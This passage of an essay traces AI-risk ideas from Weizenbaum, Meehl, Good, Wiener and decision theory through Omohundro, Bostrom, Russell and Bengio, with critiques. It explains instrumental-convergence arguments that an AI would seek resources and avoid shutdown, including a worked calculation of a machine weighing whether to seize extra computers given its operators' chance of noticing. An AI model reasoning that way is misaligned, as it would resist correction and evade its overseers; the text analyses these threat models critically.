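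Weizenbaum adopted Horkheimer's argument and attacked what he called the imperialism of instrumental reason. In one of his examples, summarised in the University of St Andrews' *Computer Power and Human Reason*, a group of scientists wanted to stop the carpet bombing of Vietnam. They did not think a moral objection would be enough, so they proposed a technical alternative, the widespread use of landmines.

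The book mixes several arguments, and Sarasin (2022), rereading it after more than 40 years, found it sweeping and contradictory. Buchanan (1976), in *Review of Joseph Weizenbaum's Computer Power and Human Reason*, reduced it to three steps:

1. It is wrong to cause people to be treated as less than whole persons.
2. Computers can never fully understand human problems, because some human experience cannot be put into language.
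3. It is therefore wrong to give computers tasks that require understanding of human problems and empathy with them.

This version makes a moral conclusion depend on a technical premise, so the existence of a sufficiently capable machine would refute the argument. Buchanan also doubted the first step, because treating people as anonymous is sometimes right, as in voting.

### McCarthy's reply

In his review, McCarthy called the book moralistic and incoherent. He read it as claiming that computers could not reason as powerfully as people and listing tasks that computers should not do. He thought a task that nobody should do is no worse when a computer does it. He also saw no reason to object to a program treating psychiatric patients if it could cure them.

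Weizenbaum (1976), in *A Response to John McCarthy*, denied the first reading. He saw no way to bound machine intelligence, but he thought that a computer's experience of the world would always differ from a person's, which would leave its intelligence alien to some human affairs. He accepted that "should not" was a main point. He feared that a patient who confided in a machine would come to see himself as an object, and he noted that prefrontal lobotomy also "cures" some disorders but harms the patient.

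In *Reply to Weizenbaum's Reply and Challenge to a Debate*, McCarthy (1976) answered that lobotomy does not cure people if it destroys essential parts of their personalities. He also pointed out that people who are deaf and blind develop much the same view of the world as others, so a difference in experience need not prevent understanding. This is a good reply to the claim that understanding requires identical experience, but it is weaker evidence about machines, because a deaf and blind person still grows up with a body and other people.

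He also argued that bad uses of rationality do not discredit it. If a program gives wrong answers because someone gave it wrong assumptions, he wrote, the assumptions are to blame. That explains Dantzig's vinegar but not the landmines, where the scientists' mistake, if they made one, was to argue about means when they objected to the end.

The dispute over therapy was partly about facts. Researchers could investigate whether patients who talk to a program come to think of themselves as objects, but neither man had evidence. Weizenbaum also wanted scientists to refuse work when an inner voice told them it was wrong. Buchanan objected that the public needed reasons, because nobody else can hear that voice.

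Buchanan took the third claim more seriously. He agreed that managers and doctors had handed some of their responsibility to technology, and that programs too complex for anyone to understand had made this easier. He wanted programs that could show their reasoning, and managers who understood that reasoning and were willing to override it.

Weizenbaum himself did not always distinguish what computers should not do from what they cannot do. In The New York Review of Books in 1983, he called a Japanese project's prospects of full success "very dim" if words such as "judgment" and "understanding" kept their usual meanings.

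### Reckoning and caring

The philosopher and computer scientist Brian Cantwell Smith restated the first claim after neural networks had made Dreyfus's version of it outdated. In *The Promise of Artificial Intelligence* (2019), he called what computers do "reckoning" and accepted that they might become extraordinarily good at it. He used "judgment" to mean deliberate thought, grounded in ethical commitment, by someone who takes responsibility for fitting it to the situation. A person with judgment cares whether her picture of the world is true and gives it up when it proves wrong. Smith thought neither rule-based programs nor machine learning had produced anything that cared in this way.

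His two practical worries were that people would use reckoning in situations that needed judgment, and that they would be so impressed by reckoning that they came to expect nothing more from each other.

It is hard to say what observation would count against Smith's distinction between reckoning and judgment. A machine that always revised its picture of the world when evidence contradicted it would behave like something that cared. Smith could reply that it was only reckoning very well, much as a lookup table can play perfect noughts and crosses without calculating. His distinction may still be right, but a parole board deciding whether to trust a program would learn more from how the program behaves on unusual cases than from asking whether it has judgment.

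### When formulas beat experts

The psychologist Paul Meehl compared judgment with calculation in *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction* (1954). He collected about 20 studies in which experts and simple statistical formulas had predicted the same things, such as who would do well in training or break parole. In all but one, the formula did at least as well as the experts.

Later researchers kept finding the same thing. In *Clinical versus Mechanical Prediction* (2000), William Grove and colleagues combined 136 studies from medicine and psychology. By the count most favourable to formulas, formulas were clearly more accurate than experts in almost half of the studies, experts were clearly more accurate in only eight, and the rest were close to ties. On average, formulas were about 10 per cent more accurate.

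The formulas need not be clever. Robyn Dawes (1979), in *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making*, described a study of graduate students in psychology at the University of Oregon. A correlation of 0 means that a prediction is worthless and 1 that it is perfect. The admissions committee's ratings had a correlation of 0.19 with how professors later rated the same students. A formula with equal weights did much better, at 0.48:

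score = undergraduate grades + test result + quality of undergraduate college,

with each item measured by how far it was above or below the average, in units of its usual spread. Oregon could follow up only the students it had admitted, which probably makes the committee look worse than it was, because its own ratings had already removed the applicants it thought weakest. But Dawes had similar results from other settings.

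One reason formulas can predict better than experts is that they are consistent. An expert may weigh the same test result differently in the morning and in the afternoon, while a formula gives it the same weight every time. Dawes reported that even a formula fitted to an expert's own past predictions usually predicted better than the expert did.

Meehl knew that formulas have limits. If a formula predicts that a professor will almost certainly go to the cinema tonight, anyone who knows he has just broken his leg should ignore it. But in practice, experts who can override a formula tend to find too many such exceptions, and their predictions are often worse than the formula's own.

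These studies show that experts are often overrated as predictors. They are weaker evidence about judgment as a whole, because a person had to decide that grades and test results were worth adding, and that professors' ratings were a good measure of a student.

### Recht's reply

In *The Irrational Decision* (2026), Benjamin Recht, a machine learning researcher at Berkeley, accepts Meehl's result but limits its scope. According to *AI has limits, even if many AI people can't see them*, he thinks formulas outperform human judgment when the outcome is clearly defined, the data are good and there are clear reference cases. Predicting grades meets these conditions fairly well, but a council choosing between a playground and a fire station has no agreed outcome to predict.

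He adds that tests of machines favour the machines. Researchers usually compare programs by running them on the same data and scoring the results, for example by the percentage of photographs correctly identified as cats or dogs. This leaves out tasks that cannot be scored. Anyone who can say precisely how people outperform a machine has defined such a score, and engineers can then build a machine to do better on it.

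Recht's point explains why a list of benchmark victories can mislead, but it makes the limit he places on machine learning hard to test. He offers no reliable way to tell beforehand which problems machine learning will solve. He also says nobody knows how to turn "good driver" into a clean statistical outcome, yet self-driving cars have improved a great deal. If every success counts as proof that the task was measurable after all, no success can count against his claim. Training on human comparisons gets around part of the difficulty, because people can say which of two answers they prefer without being able to define a good answer. But this measures what those people preferred, which may not be what anyone needed.

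Cho, in *The Irrational Decision by Recht [2026]*, writes as a machine learning researcher who had a rare thyroid cancer in his thirties. He stresses that optimisation gives results that hold on average, while people want to know what will happen to them. He quotes Recht's line "Machines can make decisions. Only people can choose", which is close to Weizenbaum's distinction.

Kun (2026) mostly agrees with Recht about rationality but objects that computers have little to do with it. Recht's targets include school closures during the pandemic, some cancer screening and the overuse of statistical tests, and Kun points out that all these failures could have happened "on pencil and paper". The scheme that assigns new American doctors to hospitals, which Recht counts as a success, ran for nearly 50 years before it used computers, relying instead on a day of hectic phone calls.

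Kun also doubts that a clear measure is enough. He works on compilers, programs that translate code into machine instructions. Engineers can measure a compiled program's speed and memory use exactly, but they rarely search for the best possible version, because that would take too long.

He is right about the history, since de Prony's servants followed mechanical rules long before anyone built an electronic computer. But computers matter more to Buchanan's worry than to Recht's. An applicant to Oregon could check Dawes's formula by hand, but even the engineers who train a large neural network usually can't say why it gave a particular answer.

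### Capability and authority

The claim that machines cannot judge has weakened the most. Language models now handle many riddles, everyday problems and translations that depend on context, all tasks that Dreyfus thought no program could do. Recht could answer that people can check a translation or the answer to a riddle, but can't check a council's choice between a playground and a fire station in the same way. Smith could still say that the models don't care whether their answers are true.

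Better machines may strengthen the claim that people forget how to judge, because people get less practice. Heron raises a similar worry about Daston's history of rules. When an upheaval such as a pandemic makes thin rules unworkable and thick ones return, people may no longer have the skill to adapt the thick rules to new cases. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) provide some evidence from medicine, in a study of doctors in Poland who had begun using AI to spot growths during colonoscopies. When these doctors worked without the AI, they found growths in 22 per cent of patients, down from 28 per cent before it was introduced. The study was not a randomised trial, so something else may have changed too.

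The claim that machines should not judge depends much less on what they can do. Suppose the parole board's program correctly gives a prisoner a 20 per cent chance of reoffending. The board still has to decide whether that is low enough to release him, and a more accurate program would not settle this. If a programmer built in a threshold, the programmer would have made the decision. Being good at judging also does not give anyone the right to do it, just as a passer-by who is wiser than the judge may not sentence the defendant.

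But people can give that right to a rule. New doctors and hospitals accept the results of the matching scheme because they joined it on those terms. Kun reports that Recht's most important condition is that people keep the power to change the rules. A prisoner did not choose the parole board's program and can't change it, so he needs someone with the authority to hear his objection and overrule the result.

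## How these parts became AI risk's model of an agent

In the early 1960s the British statistician I. J. Good wrote that the first machine to surpass people at every intellectual task would be the last invention people needed to make, so long as it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". Writers on AI risk took this forecast from Good, but they based their picture of how such a machine would choose on expected utility theory, which they learned from other sources.

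### Good's ultraintelligent machine

Good trained as a pure mathematician and joined the British codebreakers at Bletchley Park in May 1941. *The Secret Life of I. J. Good* (Zabell, 2023) explains that Good learned his Bayesian approach there from Alan Turing. To test a guess about the German navy's cipher machine, Turing scored each clue by how much more likely the clue was if the guess was right than if the guess was wrong. He used a logarithmic unit, the deciban, so that codebreakers could add scores instead of multiplying odds. The machine's wheels could go in 336 orders, so the odds against any one order start at 335 to 1. Two independent clues that are each ten times as likely if that order is right than if it is wrong add 20 decibans, which cuts the odds against it to 3.35 to 1.

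After the war, Good wrote one of the first books on subjective probability. Savage called it a "landmark", according to Good's CV (Virginia Tech 2004). In a 1951 lecture, reprinted in *Rational Decisions* (Good 1992), Good related Abraham Wald's statistical decision theory to the theory of rational behaviour. He worked for British signals intelligence from 1948 to 1959, then for the Admiralty, and from 1962 to 1964 as a consultant to the Institute for Defense Analyses, an American military research centre. While consulting there, he finished the first draft of his paper on intelligent machines in April 1963. A blog post, flyingpenguin's *Good 1964*, reprints his thanks to the woman at the institute who typed it.

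His career is therefore as much a part of Cold War rationality as Arrow's or Howard's, but his best-known argument draws little on it. Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any person at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of these activities, so the machine could design a better one, and Good expected an "intelligence explosion" to follow. The argument does not require the machine to have a utility function. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, Good (1965) expected the machine to contain a vast amount of artificial neural circuitry, and hoped to explain its behaviour with a version of the psychologist Donald Hebb's theory that thoughts correspond to assemblies of nerve cells.

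Good had come closer to the later model in a lecture at IBM in December 1958, published as *Speculations on Perceptrons and Other Automata* (Good 1959). He defined learning for an organisation that has an aim and a procedure for achieving it. The organisation learns if it uses experience to change the procedure in a way that tends to improve it. He also wanted a machine to give simpler hypotheses a higher initial probability and then revise the probabilities by Bayes's rule. He said the important thing would be to give machines the aim of serving human beings.

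The Singularity Institute, which Eliezer Yudkowsky co-founded in 2000 and which later became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, adopted Good's phrase "intelligence explosion" for the event it hoped to make go well. It expected the danger to come from competition for resources that people need to survive, and considered a robot rebellion out of resentment to be science fiction. Good's account of the explosion did not explain why a machine would want those resources, so the institute's writers needed a theory of what machines would do with their intelligence.

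### Wiener and the wrong purpose

Norbert Wiener, a mathematician at MIT, came to the subject from cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines. *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (Wiener, 1960) rejects the popular belief that only what people put into a machine can come out of it. Checkers programs that learned could already beat their programmers after 10 to 20 hours of play.

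Wiener wrote that von Neumann and Morgenstern's game theory might suggest how such machines work but "does not actually describe them". A minimax strategy is designed for a perfect opponent, but real opponents have limits. Admiral Nelson, for example, fought boldly because he judged from the continental navies' record that they were inexperienced. If he had assumed that they would always find the best reply, he would have had to fight a long, indecisive war that he might have lost.

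The article warns that people may lack the feedback they need to control a machine. A patient with locomotor ataxia may have healthy muscles but cannot stand, because he cannot sense his body's position. Similarly, a supervisor with a working off switch may not know when to use it if the machine acts faster than she can follow. Wiener imagined a bottle factory programmed for maximum productivity, whose owner goes bankrupt with a warehouse of unsaleable bottles before he learns he should have stopped production six months earlier. A machine that learned to fight nuclear wars from war games might win on points while sacrificing national survival. He wrote that when people cannot step in, they had better be sure that "the purpose put into the machine is the purpose which we really desire".

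Wiener's warning closely resembles Hitch's criterion problem, but Wiener does not mention Hitch. He draws instead on tales of literal-minded magic. In W. W. Jacobs's "The Monkey's Paw", a man wishes for £200 and receives it as compensation for his son's death. The warning also does not depend on a machine that weighs probabilities and utilities, since in another tale Wiener uses, the sorcerer's apprentice nearly drowns because an enchanted broom keeps carrying water.

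### The textbook agent

Expected utility entered mainstream AI through Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's 1995 textbook, *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*. They defined the field's aim as building machines that act rationally, rather than machines that think rationally, think like people or act like people. Their rational agent takes the action it can expect to do best on a performance measure, given its knowledge and everything it has observed so far.

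The chapters on decisions borrow explicitly from earlier work, presenting von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms, the principle of maximising expected utility, and Bellman's equation for decisions over time. The chapter on games covers minimax, and Pearl's networks represent the agent's beliefs. Methods that had belonged to different departments became parts of one agent. *A survey of research questions for robust and beneficial AI* describes the resulting field as having focused on intelligent agents for about 20 years, with a criterion of intelligence related to "statistical and economic notions of rationality".

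Later editions of the textbook use a robot vacuum cleaner to warn about the choice of measure. If the designer scores the robot by how much dirt it picks up, it can get the highest score by dumping the dirt on the floor and cleaning it up again. Russell and Norvig advise designers to score the state they want, which here is a clean floor. This is sound advice for a vacuum cleaner because a person can easily say what a good result looks like.

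### AIXI term by term

Marcus Hutter, a computer scientist then working in Switzerland, defined AIXI around 2000 to describe an agent that could do well in any environment a computer could simulate. At step *t* it takes the action

arg max over *a*ₜ of Σ(*o*ₜ, *r*ₜ) … max over *a*ₘ of Σ(*o*ₘ, *r*ₘ) { [*r*ₜ + … + *r*ₘ] × Σ(*q*) 2<sup>−ℓ(*q*)</sup> }.

- *a*ₜ is the action at step *t*, and *o*ₜ and *r*ₜ are the observation and the reward that follow it. The last step is *m*.
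- "arg max" picks out the action that gives the largest result.
- [*r*ₜ + … + *r*ₘ] is the total reward from now to the end.
- The alternating "max" and Σ are Bellman's recursion written out in full. At every future step the agent takes its best action, and it averages over what might happen next.
- *q* is any program that, given the agent's actions, would output exactly the observations and rewards so far and the future ones under consideration.
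- ℓ(*q*) is the length of the program in bits. Each extra bit halves the program's weight.

Suppose only two programs fit everything the agent has seen, one 10 bits long and the other 12. Their weights are 1/1,024 and 1/4,096, a ratio of four to one, so the agent treats the shorter program as 80 per cent likely to be right. With one step left, it can take an action that gives a reward of 10 if the shorter program is right and nothing otherwise, or one that gives 6 either way. The first has an expected reward of 8, so the agent takes it. If an earlier observation had ruled out the shorter program, the agent would have taken the second.

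Hutter presented AIXI as a combination of sequential decision theory, Bellman's subject, and the work of Ray Solomonoff. Solomonoff had proposed weighting programs by their length in a 1960 report written under an Air Force contract. Good made similar remarks about simplicity while Solomonoff was developing his theory, but the similarity alone does not show that either man influenced the other.

Bellman's planner needs a list of states and their probabilities, and Savage's chooser needs a small world. AIXI needs neither because it considers every program at once. But no computer can run it, since there are infinitely many programs and no general method for telling which of them will ever produce an output. The designer also still has to choose where the rewards come from, how far ahead the agent looks, and which programming language is used to measure the programs' lengths.

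### Omohundro's drives

The computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued in 2008 that advanced AI systems with very different goals would develop the same "drives", meaning tendencies that appear unless designers counteract them. He started with a system that can rewrite its own program.

| Step in the argument | What supports it |
|---|---|
| A system with a goal will want to improve itself, because a better system is more likely to achieve the goal. | Means-end reasoning |
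| It will find and remove inconsistencies in its choices, because they waste resources. | The money pump, plus a prediction about how such a system will revise itself |
| Once its choices are consistent, it acts as if maximising expected utility. | **Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem if the odds are given, Savage's if the system has to supply its own** |
| For most utility functions, it can expect to do better with more resources, if it stays switched on and if nobody changes its utility function. | Facts about the world |
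| It will therefore seek resources and protect itself and its goals. | The steps above |

Omohundro illustrated the waste with a traveller who prefers the first of three Californian cities to the second, the second to the third, and the third to the first, and so spends a lot of time on taxi rides.

A representation theorem supports only the third row. The theorem would still hold if a system never removed its inconsistencies, so the prediction in the second row needs separate support. Omohundro also expected self-improving systems to write down their goals as explicit utility functions, so that they could check each revision against the goal. That goes beyond the theorem, which shows only that consistent choices can be described with a utility function.

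The fourth row is plausible for any goal that takes materials, energy or computing to achieve. Omohundro added that the drives are economic, in that a system can ignore them but will be worse off for it. Hibbard objects to the word "drive" and prefers "unintended instrumental actions". His wording has some merit, because "drive" suggests an urge like hunger, while the argument requires only a system that works out what would help it achieve its goal.

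### The hospital and the fruit trader

Yudkowsky reaches the same conclusion without assuming that the machine rewrites itself. His argument, in Arbital's *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities*, is about dominated strategies, which do worse than some available alternative by the chooser's own standards.

A trader starts with eight apples and one orange. She trades all the apples for two oranges, then one orange for two apples, and then another orange for three apples. She ends with five apples and one orange, three apples fewer than she started with. No fixed exchange rate between apples and oranges can explain her trades, because she gave four apples for each orange and later traded one orange for two apples and another for three.

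The same reasoning applies to a hospital administrator who cares only about saving as many lives as possible. He can spend $1 million on a liver transplant that saves one child, or $10,000 on training nurses in hygiene, which saves an expected 100 patients. If he buys the transplant and refuses the training, he could save more people by moving money from the transplant to the training. Apart from complications with very large purchases, if no such change would save more lives, his spending looks as if he put a single price on a life. He may never have thought of such a price, and may find the idea offensive.

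Arbital then extends the argument to uncertain outcomes, where the weights on the possible outcomes must behave like probabilities. This extension belongs to the tradition of Dutch book arguments and Savage, which Arbital treats as a large family of theorems that all lead to expected utility.

Arbital's step from trader to machine differs from Omohundro's. According to Arbital, perfect coherence usually takes too much computing, but if a machine is much more intelligent than people, they will not be able to spot its remaining mistakes, so it will look coherent to them. This claim is about what observers can detect, so it would hold even if the machine had no utility function inside it.

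Smart and colleagues' claim that researchers mostly rely on rational choice theory without realising it is less convincing for this group of writers. The *Decision Theory FAQ* (2013), on LessWrong, the discussion site Yudkowsky started, states in its first answer that decision theory is "also known as rational choice theory".

### Bostrom's two theses

In 2012 the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom separated two claims that the earlier arguments had combined. His orthogonality thesis is that a machine of almost any level of intelligence could have almost any final goal. His instrumental convergence thesis, which builds on Omohundro's work, is that sufficiently intelligent agents with many different final goals will pursue similar intermediate ones, because these help achieve nearly any final goal.

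The orthogonality thesis relies on the idea of instrumental reason. Bostrom used "intelligence" to mean something like skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends, and such skill can serve any end. The utility axioms are a precise version of the same idea, but the thesis does not depend on them. A machine that satisfices, or that makes Allais's choices, could also be highly intelligent and care only about collecting spoons. Bostrom compares the thesis to the eighteenth-century philosopher David Hume's view that reason alone cannot supply aims.

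For the convergence thesis, Bostrom can show without any theorem that resources are useful to most agents, but to predict that a machine will take them he needs something like an expected-utility calculation, with its probabilities filled in. A driver who has not decided where to go still has a reason to fill the tank, and nobody has to measure her utilities to see this. The calculation becomes necessary when getting the resource is risky. Suppose a machine has a 90 per cent chance of finishing its task, and would have a 95 per cent chance if it took over some extra computers. If there is a 10 per cent chance that its operators would notice and shut it down, taking the computers lowers its chance of success to 0.9 × 0.95, or 85.5 per cent. If the chance of being noticed and shut down is only 2 per cent, taking them raises its chance of success to 93.1 per cent.

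In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler (2019) points out that researchers typically model a superintelligence as a rational agent with a utility function, and that this abstraction began as an idealised model of human decision makers.

### Russell's standard model

In *Human Compatible* (2019), Russell turned against part of his own textbook's approach, which he called the "standard model". In this model, people build an optimising machine, give it a fixed objective and leave it to find the best way to achieve that objective. He found the same model in operations research, statistics, economics and control theory. He quoted Wiener's sentence about purpose to explain what is wrong with the model, thereby applying a warning from cybernetics to the agent from decision theory.

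Like Omohundro, Stuart Russell argued that a machine with a fixed objective has a reason to keep itself switched on. To remedy this, he proposed making the machine uncertain about what people want and having it learn this from their behaviour.

Suppose a robot is considering an action that it thinks is equally likely to be worth 10 or −6 to its owner. If it acts at once, the expected value is 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × (−6) = 2. If it switches itself off, the value is 0. If it tells the owner its plan and leaves the off switch alone, the owner will allow the action if it is worth 10 and switch the robot off if it is worth −6, so the expected value is 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 0 = 5. The robot's best option is therefore to let the owner decide.

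The difference between 5 and 2 is the value of information, which Howard and his colleagues had calculated for hurricanes. Russell drops the fixed objective but keeps expected utility, and uses it to give the robot a reason to accept correction. The robot loses this reason if it becomes certain that the action is worth 10, because it can then learn nothing from the owner's decision. The reason is also weaker if the owner often makes mistakes.

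### Beliefs without goals

Bengio and colleagues draw a more drastic conclusion from the same literature. They want developers to hold off on building superintelligent agents unless these can be made safe by design. In their account, a system's agency depends on its intelligence, its affordances (what it is able to do) and how strongly it pursues goals. A person with locked-in syndrome may be highly intelligent but has no affordances.

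Bengio and his co-authors cite Russell and Norvig's textbook on planning by explicit search, and Omohundro, Bostrom and Russell on the dangers of agency, so they take the Cold War model of an agent mostly from later writers. They also rely on a 2022 paper by Michael Cohen, Hutter and Michael Osborne for the claim that an agent which maximises reward would do best to seize control of the reward and protect itself from interference, if it could. Hutter's co-authorship of that paper is a direct link to AIXI, and Cohen is also one of Bengio's co-authors.

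They use a comparison from nuclear strategy to describe a conflict between people and such an agent. Peace is stable between two countries that can each destroy the other, but not if one finds a way to win with near certainty. Zagare's peaceful equilibrium depends on the same condition.

They propose instead to build a "Scientist AI", which keeps the agent's beliefs and leaves out its goals. It would develop theories to explain its data and use them to estimate how likely an answer is to be true or an event to happen. People could use it to check other systems. When an agent proposed an action, the Scientist AI would estimate the probability of various harms, and the action would go ahead only if those probabilities were within limits people had set.

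Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that someone could turn their non-agentic system into an agent. A user would only have to ask it how to achieve a goal, carry out the answer, report what happened and ask again. The user's goal would then serve as the missing utility function. They rely on technical guardrails, security and law to prevent this.

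## Whether AI risk thinking inherited the blind spots

Bengio's Scientist AI is a decision theorist's agent with one part removed. Even people who want to avoid building rational agents describe the alternative in terms that von Neumann, Savage and their colleagues supplied. This origin is not, on its own, a good reason to distrust the whole field, though some critics treat it as one. Rejecting an idea because of where it came from is the genetic fallacy. The simplex method, for example, began in Air Force planning but works just as well for finding a cheap diet for a school canteen.

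History is more useful for suggesting which assumptions to check. RAND's client had already chosen the enemy and the war, so RAND's analysts had little reason to ask whether conflict was normal or whether the aim was worth having. An assumption that was harmless there may cause harm when people apply the model to another problem. Five are worth checking: that the ends are given, that all values fit on one scale, that someone can list the possibilities in advance, that conflict is the normal case, and that consistency is a mark of intelligence.

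Benjamin Recht thinks the people who build language models adopted the whole outlook of Cold War rational choice theory. In his blog post *The Rationality of the Language Machines* (7 May 2026), he attacks "the Bostrom-Russell nonsense that intelligence is attached to singular objective functions". He finds this belief odd in people whose products work in ordinary language, which has the ambiguity that the early mathematicians tried to keep out of decisions. He compares taking a chatbot's advice about one's life to consulting a magic eight ball. Yet developers still build these systems by optimising them, first to fit a large body of text and then to please users, and they measure progress by average benchmark scores.

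That describes the methods fairly, but a system built by optimising need not itself be an optimiser. The phrase "Bostrom-Russell" also groups together two people who disagree. Stuart Russell wrote that "the standard model of AI is a dead end" (quoted in Naudé 2022, *The Future Economics of Artificial Intelligence*). He gave up the fixed objective but kept expected utility, so he inherited only some of the assumptions.

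### Ends taken as given

The utility axioms allow an agent to have any goal, and so does Bostrom's orthogonality thesis. AI risk writers can hardly have overlooked this assumption, since they have named it and argued for it.

Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, reconstruct the standard argument for existential risk from AI with two premises: that superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect and would be out of human control, and that any level of intelligence can go with any goal. They accept both premises but think "intelligence" changes its meaning between them, in which case the conclusion does not follow. The first premise concerns general intelligence, the kind people have, but more of it. The second concerns instrumental intelligence, which is skill at reaching goals that the system never questions. They trace this second sense to the decision theory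 of von Neumann and Morgenstern.

Müller and Cannon imagine a Go program far stronger than AlphaGo. In the usual story, the program works out that it cannot win if someone turns it off and that killing everybody would improve its chances, but it never works out that "some things are more important than me winning at Go". A real Go program reaches none of these conclusions, because it has no information about anything outside the board. To reason about being turned off or killing people, it would have to step outside the game and consider what matters in the wider world. Müller and Cannon find it arbitrary to assume that a program able to do this would stop short of examining its own goal.

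For a maximiser, the line is not arbitrary. The thought about the off switch changes the program's estimate of its chance of winning, and so changes which action scores highest, while the thought about more important things doesn't affect the scores unless the program already gives those things some weight. The program could understand that second thought, discuss it intelligently and carry on as before. Müller and Cannon consider this possibility and reply that people do revise their goals after reflection, and act on the result. But people start with many goals, and when they reflect, they usually weigh one against another. In one of Müller and Cannon's own examples, an adult lets a child win at chess, but that adult already cared about the child.

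Müller and Cannon show that the thesis needs an extra assumption, not that intelligence leads to better goals. The assumption is that the machine has the motives of a maximiser rather than the jumble of motives that people have. A system trained on human writing might well have that jumble.

*A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, makes a narrower criticism from within the field. It argues that Bostrom's arguments support the possibility of a highly intelligent machine with alien goals, but that writers then proceed as if such a machine were likely. That likelihood depends on how developers train machines, and arguments about what is possible in principle cannot establish it.

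### Everything on one scale

Von Neumann and Morgenstern's completeness axiom requires an agent, given any two options, to prefer one or be indifferent between them. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* describes someone who must choose between staying in a democracy where she is at severe risk of poverty and emigrating to a country that offers material security but no political freedom. She may have good reasons for each option but no way to weigh them against each other.

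Researchers who train AI systems on human choices commonly assume a formula called Boltzmann rationality:

probability of choosing option *c* is proportional to e<sup>β × *U*(*c*)</sup>

Here *U*(*c*) is the expected utility of option *c*, and β measures how reliably people pick the better option. If β is 1 and one of two options is worth 1 unit more than the other, people choose it about 73 per cent of the time. If β is 0, they choose at random.

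Suppose a large group of people are torn between nursing and the cello, as in the earlier example. Half choose each, and the split stays the same when nursing pays $500 more. The formula then implies that nursing has the same utility with the extra $500 as without it. But when these people choose between two nursing jobs that differ only by $500 in pay, almost all take the better-paid one, which implies that the two utilities are far apart. No set of utilities fits both sets of choices, so a program that learned from them would produce a compromise that misdescribes both.

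Tan Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest modelling such choices in three stages. People first judge the options by separate concepts, such as honesty or beauty. They then weigh those judgments against each other where they can, and finally decide. Some options may stay unranked after the second stage. This model is closer to how the emigrant thinks, but a programmer would have to specify much more.

People in the field have known about the problem for years. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues cite critics from 2018 onwards, several of whom work on AI safety, and complain that everyday practice has not caught up. I count this as the clearest case of inheritance in the literature, but it weakens the proposed remedies more than the warning about AI risk. A machine with several unranked goals could still seek more computers if they would help with every goal. But training an assistant to maximise a single score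 for human approval erases the difference between a choice people found easy and one they could not make. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues would rather align each system with standards that suit its role and are agreed by the people it affects.

### A world listed in advance

Savage restricted his theory to small worlds, in which someone has listed every state, act and outcome beforehand. Naudé argues that if AI systems are expected-utility maximisers, they operate only in small worlds and so pose little threat of misalignment or runaway growth in intelligence. That would follow if a system could act only on what its designers had listed. A Go program is limited in this way, but a language model that can run commands on a computer may do things that nobody listed, whatever theory its designers had in mind.

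AI risk writers made the opposite assumption and, on this point, improved on their sources. Many of their fears involve a machine finding an option its designers left out, such as bribing its opponent at Go.

They paid less attention to how hard it is for the machine to choose a plan. In many of their stories, it considers every possible plan and picks the best. But a world described by only 300 yes-or-no facts has about 2 × 10<sup>90</sup> states, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe, so a real machine has to simplify, and it can simplify badly. Müller and Cannon compare a foot soldier, who looks for good ways to carry out an order, with a general, who has to keep working out what the problem is as the battle changes. Herbert Simon's work bears directly on this, yet Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi are surprised to find that bounded rationality has largely remained separate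 from AI.

### Conflict as the normal case

Zero-sum games suited RAND's early work because they left out any interests the two sides shared. Stories about AI risk also tend to have two sides, humanity and the machine, and only one winner. But their writers usually derive the conflict from the machine's use for resources that people also need, rather than assuming the machine is hostile.

Whether a fight follows depends on quantities that the stories seldom include. Suppose a machine can get 60 units of some resource by trading with people, or try to seize all 100 and get nothing if it fails. If it values every unit equally, seizing is better only when its chance of success is above 60 per cent. If it has no use for more than 50 units, it has no reason to attempt the seizure.

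Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström (2020) argue that an advanced machine might change its own utility function to cooperate, promise or threaten more effectively. This works only if others can see at least part of the function. Kavka's toxin puzzle shows how the change might help. In the puzzle, a predictor will pay a person a million dollars if she intends today to drink a toxin tomorrow, whether or not she then drinks it. She cannot easily form that intention, because she knows she will have no reason to drink the toxin tomorrow. A machine could rewrite itself to want the drink, let the predictor inspect the result, and collect the money. It could use the same method to make its promises to trading partners and its threats to enemies believable.

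Miller and colleagues think this conflicts with the orthogonality thesis, because the machine's intelligence would influence its goals. They add that machines in very competitive environments might end up with nearly the same utility function. This is much closer to Schelling's mixture of common and opposed interests than to a zero-sum game. Russell's robot, which gains by not disabling its off switch, is in a cooperative game with its owner. AI risk writers therefore inherited game theory without its early fixation on pure conflict, although their best-known stories still seem to reflect that fixation.

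### Consistency mistaken for intelligence

For Savage and Marschak, being rational meant obeying rules of consistency. Omohundro and Yudkowsky added the prediction that a sufficiently intelligent machine will come to obey these rules. They also gave reasons for accepting the theory. Arbital opens its discussion by asking why an artificial intelligence would "care what's academically popular", and answers that inconsistent choices waste resources.

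Still, a system can be consistent without being intelligent. A thermostat is perfectly consistent, and Bales (2023), in *Will AI Avoid Exploitation?*, notes evidence that many animals come closer to obeying the axioms than people do. One explanation is that a mind which notices more distinctions has more preferences to keep consistent. Someone comparing three outcomes has one set of three to check for a cycle, while someone comparing 100 has 161,700.

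### A warning can be a poor prediction

Defenders of AI risk arguments have a good reply to much of this criticism. RAND's analysts presented the rational agent as an example for decision-makers to follow, whereas AI risk writers describe a maximiser without judgment because they fear it. Weizenbaum feared much the same thing. Critics who object that such a machine could not question its goal or recognise an exceptional case are describing the same danger that these writers warn about.

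The reply fits Russell and Bengio well. It fits less well for the LessWrong writers who also recommend expected utility to people, since they see the machine's reasoning as ideal and only its goal as wrong. Even a sincere warning can describe the wrong danger. Developers need to worry about hidden plans and seized resources if advanced machines will pursue one goal relentlessly, but if the machines will fail erratically, the precautions should look more like those in aviation or medicine.

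Bales sets out three premises behind the prediction: that an agent who breaks any of the four utility axioms is open to a series of trades that guarantees a loss, that advanced AI will not be open to such trades, and that it is useful to know that a machine acts as if maximising expected utility. He rejects all three but finds something worth keeping in each.

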